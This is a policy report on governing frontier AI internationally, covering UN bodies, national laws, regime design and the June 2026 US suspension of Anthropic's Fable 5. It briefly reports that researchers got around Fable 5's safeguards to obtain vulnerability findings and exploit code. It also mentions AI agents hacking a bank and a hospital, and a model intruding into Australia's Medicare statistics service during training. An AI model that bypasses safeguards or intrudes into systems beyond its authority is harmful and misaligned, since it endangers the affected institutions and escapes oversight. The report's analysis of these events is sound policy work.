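The veto does not apply to procedural matters, such as whether to hold a meeting. France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a ministerial briefing on frontier AI on 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to get, which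 would bring the technology within the Council's remit. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reported that members had disagreed in a debate a year earlier about whether AI governance should be centralised or left to national frameworks.

The Security Council has also made general law on at least one related subject. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, requires every state to have laws that stop private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No parliament had to ratify it. A similar resolution could require every state, including those that had joined no AI treaty, to make its developers test whether frontier models can help people make or acquire such weapons. Some governments objected in 2004 that fifteen countries were legislating for every country, and that objection would be stronger today because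 two of the fifteen build nearly all frontier models.

Enforcement through the Council has a mixed record. The IAEA's Board has referred several states to it:

- **North Korea**, in February 2003. The Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after the country had tested a nuclear weapon.
- **Iran**, in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December.
- **Syria**, in June 2011. The Council took no action.

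The permanent members of the UN Security Council mostly agreed about Iran and disagreed about Syria. An AI agency that relied on referrals to the Council would depend on the same agreement. Its founders would therefore do better to let its own members impose penalties, such as loss of access to chips, and to use the Council mainly when a country without a veto shelters a dangerous project.

### One central body or many

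Suppose the network of AI security institutes and the ITU each publish a test of whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, and a model fails either test if it scores above 20 percent. The network's testers switch off the model's safeguards and spend weeks drawing out its abilities, while the ITU's testers question the finished product as a customer would. The same model scores 35 percent on the network's test and 6 percent on the ITU's. Its developer tells the health ministry in Nairobi that the model passed the ITU's international test, and a rival company points out that it failed the network's.

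In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew six criteria from the history of other international regimes, all of which are relevant to this conflict.

- **Political power.** A single body with a broad mandate carries more weight than several small ones. If one organisation wrote the test, no rival certificate would exist for the developer to show.
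- **Efficiency and participation.** With one body, the developer pays for one test and Kenya sends officials to one set of meetings. This matters most to small governments, which cannot staff ten forums.
- **Slowness and brittleness.** A central body takes longer to set up and to change, and if it makes a mistake or a few members capture it, there is nothing to fall back on. With two tests, the gap between 35 and 6 percent at least shows that something needs explaining.
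- **Breadth against depth.** Strict rules keep states away, and a body that wants everyone tends to weaken its rules. One worldwide test might well be the easier one.
- **Forum shopping.** States and companies take a question to whichever body favours them. Here the developer would advertise the ITU result.
- **Policy coordination.** Somebody has to make the rules fit together. A central body can do this internally, while separate bodies have to negotiate.

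Cihon and colleagues argue that centralising would bring political power and efficiency, but also slower decisions and shallower commitments. They think its effects on coordination and forum shopping, where states take an issue to whichever institution suits them best, depend on how well the founders design the body. They note that forum shopping can be useful. In the 1980s the United States, unhappy with the UN's intellectual property agency, moved the subject into trade talks and won strict patent rules. Developing countries later pressed their case for cheap medicines at the WHO, which was more sympathetic, an option they would not have had if a single body had governed patents.

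"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" (2020) concludes that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. The paper predicted that fragmentation would probably persist for the time being, and it has.

Klein and Patrick (2024) expect a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions, to govern AI rather than a single institution, because the technology raises too many different problems and governments' interests differ too much. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment), they argue that governments should plan for this and put their effort into making the parts fit together.

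If one of the two tests is stricter than the other but they do not contradict each other, a developer that can pass the stricter one can pass both, and the only added burden is a second round of testing. A cautious ministry could ask for both results. A regime complex can handle this overlap fairly well, and the two results together are more informative than either alone because they measure different things, as the institutes' scores for Llama did.

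This arrangement works badly when the rules are incompatible. If the ITU required testers to publish every transcript and the network forbade them to publish answers about pathogens, no developer could comply with both, and neither body could overrule the other. Regulators would have to choose between the two rules, and those in different countries would choose differently.

Food safety shows how organisations can set standards together without merging. Since the 1960s, the UN's food agency and the WHO have run a joint commission, the Codex Alimentarius, while remaining otherwise separate. It writes a single set of food standards, which the WTO treats as a benchmark in trade disputes. A joint commission on AI testing could likewise set common standards for the parts of testing that are safe to publish, such as how to report uncertainty or when to switch off safeguards, and leave the secret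 questions to national institutes. China belongs to the ITU but not to the network, so the commission would also require Chinese and Western testers to agree. This is its main difficulty, because the Americans could easily decide to keep separate tests rather than negotiate a common one.

### Why Ho and colleagues propose four institutions

Ho and colleagues (2023) list several tasks: building scientific consensus, supporting safety research, developing or sharing advanced AI, setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and perhaps controlling inputs such as chips. They divide these among four institutions.

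| Institution | Task | Main obstacle | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | Thin evidence and political pressure | The UN scientific panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help states to apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | Slow standard-setting and reluctant states | None |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Access can spread dangerous abilities | WAICO, in part |
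| AI Safety Project | Gather researchers and computing power for work on safety | Companies' secrets and a shortage of researchers | None, though the network of institutes shares some research |

Establishing facts and setting rules are hard to combine because negotiators have a stake in what the facts are found to be. A government that dislikes a proposed limit on biological risk can attack the limit or the evidence for it. If the same body produces both, its scientists will feel pressure to fit their findings to the diplomats' compromise.

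Spreading a technology and restricting it also conflict. A body that wins praise for every country it supplies has a reason to overlook a weak safeguard in one of them. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and divided the two jobs between separate agencies.

Combining research and inspection in one institution would also be awkward. A safety project would need companies to lend it staff and give it access to their models, and they would be much less willing to do so if its findings went straight to an inspector. Inspectors, in turn, would be judging companies that supplied some of their colleagues.

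The IAEA is a counterexample, since it has combined promotion and inspection for nearly seventy years, partly by giving technical help to states that accept inspection. Four separate institutions could not offer that exchange unless they agreed to link their decisions, for example by letting the Collaborative share models only with countries that meet the Governance Organisation's standards. Separation therefore protects each institution's judgement but makes coordination more important. In this respect, the proposal by Ho and colleagues resembles a small, planned regime complex.

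Only the first of the four has a fairly close equivalent. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory body's 2024 report, considers an international AI agency but does not recommend one for now, though it says one might become necessary if the risks grow more serious.

### From the Global Digital Compact to Geneva

The UN's own work on AI began more cooperatively. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it.

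That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that is part of the broader Pact for the Future. In it they promised to create the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The Global Dialogue is a meeting open to all governments and to companies, researchers and civil society. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Participants discuss subjects such as safety, human rights, access to AI and how national rules can work together, and the co-chairs write a summary. Participants do not negotiate a text, so the Dialogue can put a subject on the agenda but cannot create commitments.

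Guterres said in November that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He presumably did not count UNESCO's work on AI ethics. But the figure is close to the 118 countries that his advisory body found were not part of any of the seven main initiatives, which suggests that the Dialogue reached most of the governments those initiatives had left out.

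Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five statements four years earlier, the Center on International Cooperation reported. Their positions differed. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN, while Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

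### The Bridgetown call

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres asked states there "to develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported. The call that the summit issued was more modest. According to allAfrica, it asks member states to "begin discussions" on such a framework. It lists six elements:

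1. shared safety measures
2. common approaches to testing
3. clear safeguards and standards
4. basic transparency requirements
5. independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
6. support so that every country can apply all of this

In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, described a framework that countries can use to build their own AI safety systems. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. Guterres also ruled out a single model for all countries. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that he wanted comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents.

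The United States already has a similar document, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. It tells organisations how to identify, measure and manage the risks of their systems. If the UN's version had the same status, it would not bind developers, and regulators could still write different rules. But it would give regulators common terms and methods, which would help with conflicts such as the one between the two tests.

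The fifth element is harder to reconcile with Gill's description. Independent evaluation can be voluntary, but oversight usually means that somebody can require an answer. Governments will have to choose between an evaluator that publishes its findings and one that can demand access to a model, and the call does not specify which.

The summit's format partly explains the vagueness. Global Issues reported that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left out military uses of AI. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* called the closing declaration a political appeal and found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to it.

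Much of the summit was about countries that are unlikely to build frontier models. Gill, citing the World Bank, said high-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Participants proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres wants a global fund for AI training and infrastructure that would start with about 3 billion dollars, but Berliner Zeitung noted that the declaration named no donors.

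Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants sales of foreign AI models to be conditional on the buyer being able to shut the model off in an emergency. This needs no UN framework, but a small country acting alone could hardly impose the condition on OpenAI or Google. Dozens of countries with the same clause in their purchasing rules might succeed, and a UN process is a good place for them to agree on the wording.

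### A divided committee and the calendar

Two days after Bridgetown, the UN announced that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, had approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant gives 42 abstentions and lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors.

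The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI and supports the panel and the Dialogue. Governments had already accepted nearly all of this in the Compact, and most of the opposition concerned how Russia had gone about it. The EU thought the text was an attempt to influence another UN digital process before the substantive talks had begun, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Mexico voted for it but asked the others to respect the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

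America's allies voted against its wishes in February, when the Assembly appointed the panel, but many of them voted with the United States in November. Although the votes were on different questions, together they suggest that European support for the UN's work on AI does not extend to Russian-led texts.

The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, according to Kommersant. A simple majority would be enough unless the Assembly decided that the matter was an important question, in which case the draft would need two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. If the Assembly vote matched the committee's, the draft would get 79 of 136 votes, or 58 percent, and would fail under the two-thirds rule.

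| Step | What it can decide |
|---|---|
| Assembly vote on the Russian draft, December 2026 | Adopt a resolution, which would not bind states |
| Informal plenary of the Assembly, 15 December 2026 | Nothing formal; governments can state positions and choose people to lead later talks |
| Second Global Dialogue, May 2027 | No binding rules; the co-chairs write a summary and consult governments on common priorities |
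| Review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027 | Renew or change the UN's mandates on AI, and endorse a framework if one is ready |

Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, so the review of the Compact is the most natural place to adopt a framework. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will decide how much effort to put into the framework. Funding is also a problem for the second Dialogue. EconoTimes reported that Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully.

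### What the UN does well and badly

A United Nations University paper on AI governance argues that the UN should build norms and stay out of technical regulation. The history of space law offers some support for giving the UN a role in building norms. In 1963 the General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles for outer space without a vote, and most of those principles became binding in the Outer Space Treaty four years later. The declaration worked because the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on its main points. The UN turned their understanding into a rule for all countries, including those that had no rockets yet. If the United States and China agreed to ban AI help with bioweapons, the Assembly could turn that agreement into a general rule within months.

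Norm-building works less well when governments are split. If 79 of 193 members support a resolution, developers learn little from it about what the world expects, and a country that voted against it can cite the vote as a reason to ignore the norm. Sponsors would probably gain more by waiting for a text that nearly all members can accept than by winning a close vote, even though the wording would be weaker.

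Diplomats in the UN's political bodies are poorly placed to decide how many tasks a model may solve in a pathogen test, and rules made by consensus would change too slowly. But some UN agencies already write technical rules. The ITU's Radio Regulations are a binding treaty that divides the radio spectrum among uses, and governments revise them every few years. ICAO writes technical standards for aircraft. States follow the radio rules largely because a broadcaster that ignores them suffers interference too. States would have a similar reason to follow some AI rules, such as a common format for incident warnings or for identifying AI agents, and a UN agency could write them. Limits on training lack this incentive, because a country that breaks them alone may gain an advantage.

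The UN's claim to legitimacy rests on its membership. Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that it is the only body that represents the whole world, though he also admitted that institutions from the 1940s are not adequately equipped for a shift of power from states to companies. According to the United Nations, Uruguay, speaking for China and the G77, a large group of developing countries, has asked for frameworks that guarantee these countries a fair part in shaping AI rules. The United States sees universal membership as the problem. According to AP (2026), a US diplomat told the Assembly that international bodies may come under the influence of "authoritarian regimes" and that her government would work with like-minded nations instead.

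That objection is strongest against a UN body that would hold secrets or give orders, and much weaker against a forum where Barbados can complain that a foreign agent has hacked its bank. The United States already takes part in such forums when it finds them useful, as it did when it drafted the 2024 resolution. So do the companies, whose executives briefed the Security Council in September and appeared by video in Bridgetown.

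## The relation to national regulators

If a foreign AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, the Barbadian government could complain at the UN. To get the agent's logs, it would need help from a court or regulator in the developer's home country. Companies exist under national law (or, for some purposes, EU law), and usually only the authorities of that legal system can search their offices, fine them or order them to withdraw a product.

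International inspectors also depend on the powers of national authorities. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors based in The Hague visit private chemical plants, but each member state had to pass a law to allow this. In the United States, if a plant's owner refuses entry, federal officials have to ask a judge for a warrant. Foreign inspectors would need the same help to enter a data centre in Virginia if its owner refused entry.

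There are a few exceptions. The International Seabed Authority, for example, contracts directly with companies that want to mine the deep seabed, because no state owns it. Data centres stand on national territory, so AI is unlikely to become another exception.

### Four ways to connect the levels

Transnational mechanisms most commonly connect to national regulators through a treaty whose duties each state carries out under its own law. States admit chemical weapons inspectors this way, for example. Parliaments keep control, but their laws may differ considerably, and some parliaments may never pass them.

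Governments can also adopt technical standards into law. Lawmakers write a general duty and leave the detail to a standards body. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow a European standard accepted by the European Commission are presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. China does something similar less formally. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee told providers of generative AI to test their models on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and to make sure that at least 90 percent of the answers were acceptable. The text was formally only guidance, but officials have used it when deciding whether to register a service.

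Standards can be updated without a new law, which suits a technology that changes every few months, but they can still be slow to write. The European standards bodies missed their first deadline for AI Act standards, in April 2025. Until standards for general-purpose models exist, developers can rely on a code of practice that the Commission approved that year. Readers often have to pay to see standards, but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to certain toy safety standards because they formed part of EU law.

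Mutual recognition means that one regulator accepts another's tests or approvals as its own. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but that part of the agreement did not work until they rewrote it in 2017. The American drug regulator then assessed each EU country's inspectors, which took until 2019. Each side can still inspect factories itself.

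Computer security offers a closer comparison. About thirty countries recognise one another's certificates for secure products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. Since 2014 they have mostly limited this recognition to the lower levels of scrutiny, and a member can refuse a certificate on national security grounds. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities belong with the higher levels, where members generally do not trust one another's results enough to accept them.

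Joint supervision, in which several regulators watch one firm together, comes from banking. In June 1974, German officials closed the Herstatt bank at the end of the German working day. Trading partners that had already paid it German marks never received the dollars they were owed in New York. A few months later, central banks set up the Basel Committee to coordinate their supervision. They learned more from BCCI, a bank with its legal home in Luxembourg, a second base in the Cayman Islands and its main offices in London. No regulator saw the whole bank, and it was closed in 1991 after regulators discovered a vast fraud.

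The supervisor in a large bank's home country leads a "college" of regulators from the main countries where the bank operates. They exchange confidential information, agree on the main risks and plan for the bank's possible failure, while each keeps its own legal powers. The arrangement is weakest in a crisis. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed in 2008, Britain froze its British assets under a law best known for fighting terrorism, because British savers had money in the bank.

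A college for OpenAI or Anthropic would have an American chair and might include the EU's AI Office and the British and Japanese security institutes. The members could read the same test results and incident reports. But banking colleges work partly because a host regulator can close the local branch. Of the three foreign members, only the EU has comparable powers over a frontier model.

### What national laws require now

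The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Authorities in the member states enforce the rules for most other AI systems.

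The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Trump's executive order of 2 June relies on cooperation and expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026). It gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). Developers may then give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

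The government can still put pressure on companies that do not volunteer. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. In July he told a congressional committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignored the order's procedure, S&P Global (2026) reported. Developers have good reason to take this warning seriously after what happened to Anthropic in June.

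On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, during training and after release, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
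2. An internal team checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord has no common auditor or test method, though the companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they agree, two signatories could commission audits so different that a foreign regulator could not compare them. The findings go to each company's board, so foreign regulators would see them only if the company chose to share them.

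State laws are stricter. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical incidents. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Two Illinois laws apply to people who use AI. Employers must tell staff when AI influences hiring or dismissal and may not use it in ways that discriminate, and therapists may not hand treatment decisions to a chatbot.

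China regulates AI services offered to the public much more tightly than models that laboratories train in private. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep illegal content out of its answers. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

Britain has no law on frontier AI, though existing regulators apply general laws such as those on data protection and online safety. Its AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced testers of AI models, but the government could not order a company to delay a release because of a bad test result.

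### A treaty that leaves enforcement to its parties

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would connect some of these national systems. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the Council's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States. The text had to fit both the EU's detailed regulation and the United States' mixture of state laws, so it sets general duties and lets each party decide how to meet them.

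The convention covers uses of AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from the design of a system to its retirement. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, while each state chooses how to address the risks from other companies. If a ministry uses AI to decide who receives a disability benefit, the state must assess the risks, keep records that let claimants challenge the decision, and give them an effective way to complain. Each state must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

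There are three large exemptions:

- States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- It does not cover national defence.
- It does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

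The convention's research exemption leaves a gap. OpenAI's model entered Australia's Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation. A government could argue that this was research and therefore exempt, while a critic could reply that an intrusion near patients' records plainly threatens privacy. Under the convention, each party's own authorities decide the question.

Each party must have an independent body to oversee compliance and must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, called the freedom to fit measures to national law crucial for effective implementation, according to the news site Meta.mk. His ministry still planned to review national law before ratifying. This flexibility makes signing easier, but it also lets a government decide that its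 existing laws need little change.

In October 2026 the convention still needed four of the five ratifications required, so it could not enter into force by early December. The United States signed it in September 2024 under President Biden but had not ratified it.

### One model released in four places

Suppose a Californian company with $5 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan on 1 December 2026. The company's duties would be roughly as follows.

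| | At or before release | After release | Who could stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Nothing compulsory; early government access, and an outside audit if it signed the accord | No general duty for frontier models | The Commerce Department, by restricting foreign access |
| California | A published safety framework and a report on the model | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Nobody directly, but the Attorney General can sue |
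| EU | Notice that the model crosses 10^25 operations; technical documentation; evaluations that include attempts to break the safeguards; a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The Commission |
| Britain | Nothing compulsory; tests by agreement with the security institute | General duties, such as reporting personal data breaches within 72 hours | Nobody under a frontier AI law |
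| Japan | Nothing compulsory; voluntary guidelines | Cooperation with the government's AI measures, without penalties | Nobody under its AI law |

Only the EU requires an evaluation that covers the whole range of severe risks. Britain and Japan have no equivalent requirement to waive, so mutual recognition would remove little duplication in mandatory testing. At present, the reduction would mostly come from voluntary testing, where several institutes may ask for access to the same model in the same month.

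The EU could gain the most from recognizing others' tests, because it needs evidence that they already produce. It might accept a British report on biological risk instead of having its own AI Office run a test. But it could hardly accept a pass on the classified American hacking test, because its officials could not see the questions.

Repeated testing also catches dangerous abilities that a single test misses. Suppose each institute misses such an ability 20 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Two tests would both miss it 4 percent of the time, and three would all miss it 0.8 percent of the time. The second test therefore reduces the chance of a miss by 16 percentage points, and the third by only about 3. Recognition could replace the third and fourth tests with little loss of protection, but accepting a single test everywhere would lose most of the benefit. In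 practice, institutes that share methods will also share mistakes, so even the second test adds less protection than this unless its testers try something different.

National regulators should still run some tests themselves. The network's joint exercises found large differences between languages, so a Japanese regulator would still want to know how the model's safeguards work in Japanese. A sensible agreement might recognise foreign tests of hacking or biological knowledge and leave tests of language, local law and medical practice to each national regulator.

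Creating one incident report form that a company could send to every regulator is harder than it looks, because regulators' definitions and deadlines differ. California counts a loss of control over a frontier model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although other kinds of event can also qualify. If an AI company's agent broke into an Irish hospital's network and shut down its booking system without hurting anybody, the company might have to report it to regulators in Brussels but not to those in California. Regulators could adopt the shortest deadline and the widest definition for a shared form, but they would then receive more reports about minor events.

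The penalties differ even more. The EU's maximum fine for this company would be $150 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. If the EU relied on Californian oversight, the company would have much less to lose by breaking the rules.

California's law already includes a limited form of recognition. State officials may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict on incident reporting, and developers can then comply with that instead. Regulators in different countries could use the same model if they agree on what "at least as strict" means.

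### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One country's regulator can affect access to an AI model worldwide, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, Commerce ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

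The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including an older and smaller Claude and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. The company then trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests.

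Anthropic clearly wanted to show that the risk was small. By the company's own account, CAISI, the American testing institute, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Kessler told Congress that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and he attributed the assessment work to CAISI.

Commerce restored access in two stages. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but left the limits on Fable 5 in place, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

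Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chip technology to China, but never one this broad. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said that Commerce did not need their sign-off for the letter and that no interagency review took place.

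The order's legality depends on whether answering a foreigner's question exports a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is doubtful. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user receives only answers, not the model's weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that users can train a rival model on thousands of Fable's answers, which comes close to taking the technology. This reply is weak because the rules also exclude finished software from this type of export, even though skilled programmers can partly reconstruct its source code. At least one customer sued on 23 June.

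The order immediately affected governments that had no part in it and had not been told what the danger was. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that the order confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch". Britain and the EU sought exemptions, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. British testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but this gave Britain no say in the suspension.

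The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, as there is for goods with serial numbers. But Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint in this case, since the company cut off access worldwide by midnight. The argument is much stronger against controls on models with published weights. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that Chinese models, which Washington does not control, reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does.

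### What a joint rule could have changed

A rule agreed in advance between the United States and its partners might have had four parts:

1. A government that learns of a dangerous bypass gives the evidence to the developer and to the partners' testing institutes on the same day.
2. It can order the developer to block the dangerous function, or to withdraw the model if harm seems imminent.
3. Two institutes check within 72 hours whether the bypass gives users an ability that they could not get from models already on the market.
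4. A withdrawal lapses after 72 hours unless the institutes confirm the danger or the government gives its partners written reasons for continuing.

Under this rule, the evidence would have gone out on 12 June and the withdrawal would probably have ended on 15 June. Anthropic could reproduce the results on publicly available models, and independent testers could have done the same. The testers would also have needed a common measure of severity. Anthropic has proposed scoring bypasses on how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help, how much skill they require and how easily people can find them. The company designed that scale after the incident, so governments should check that it does not understate Anthropic's own problems.

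The rule still lets the government withdraw a model before testing, which matters because the next bypass may be serious. If a model could help strangers shut down power grids, three days of testing would be far too long to leave it in use by hundreds of millions of people. A mistaken withdrawal would last three days instead of 18. Wrongly letting a withdrawal lapse could do much more harm, so the fourth part lets it continue when testers are unsure.

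A joint rule could also have replaced nationality with a criterion that companies can check. Commerce itself did this when it reopened Mythos 5. Its letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, exempted listed organisations and their foreign employees. A standing list could include British hospitals or Dutch water companies, which would keep access during an emergency if they met agreed security conditions.

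Such a rule would not have stopped a determined American government. It would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, as the Framework Convention does, and that was the reason Commerce gave. Washington would also have to accept foreign opinions about its export controls, which it has shown little desire to do. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again. The rule would mainly make the exception harder to use, because officials would have to explain it to allies within three days, whereas in June even Anthropic's own lawyers did not get a written explanation.

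The other remedy is domestic. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a transparent process in law that applies equally to every developer. Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee similarly complained about private letters. A published American procedure would also help foreign customers, who could at least see what might trigger the next suspension. Just Security suggests that without wider safety rules, Commerce may have no tool except private letters.

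### Sovereignty, weak rules and small regulators

The United States has the most sovereignty to lose by linking its regulators to others, because it alone now makes the important decisions about American models. The suspension of Fable 5 gives most other countries a reason to want joint rules. They are already subject to a foreign government's decisions, and a right to notice and written reasons would give them more control.

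Loss of sovereignty is a fair objection to mutual recognition. If Japan accepts a British test that turns out to be wrong, Japanese voters cannot dismiss the testers. The agreement on medicine factories addresses this by letting each side carry out its own inspections, and an AI agreement would need the same right. Joint supervision takes away less sovereignty, because regulators in a supervisory college share information but each still makes its own decisions.

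An international agreement could pull countries down to the weakest common rule if it forbids stricter national laws. Suppose four countries use the same test of how much a model helps with pathogens, and would block a model that scores above 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent respectively. If all four must agree on one limit, the country that prefers 50 can hold out for it. The other three can keep their stricter laws if that limit is only a minimum standard, but they must accept 50 if the agreement forbids stricter laws.

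Full mutual recognition without a common limit would have the same result. A developer whose model scored 45 percent could get it approved in the most lenient country and sell it in the other three. Governments should therefore agree on a common limit before they recognise one another's approvals. They can recognise one another's test results without one, because each country can judge the results by its own limit.

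The United States is having the same argument about federal and state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

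At a December debate that Keith reported on, Matt Schruers of the tech trade group CCIA made the best case for a single rule. Some laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal data they would need to do it, so a company facing both cannot simply obey the stricter one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can try out different approaches. He opposed a proposal to suspend state rules for three years, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". An international agreement could draw on both arguments by combining the common minimum standard described earlier with uniform rules for reporting formats and test methods, where differences cause most of the trouble.

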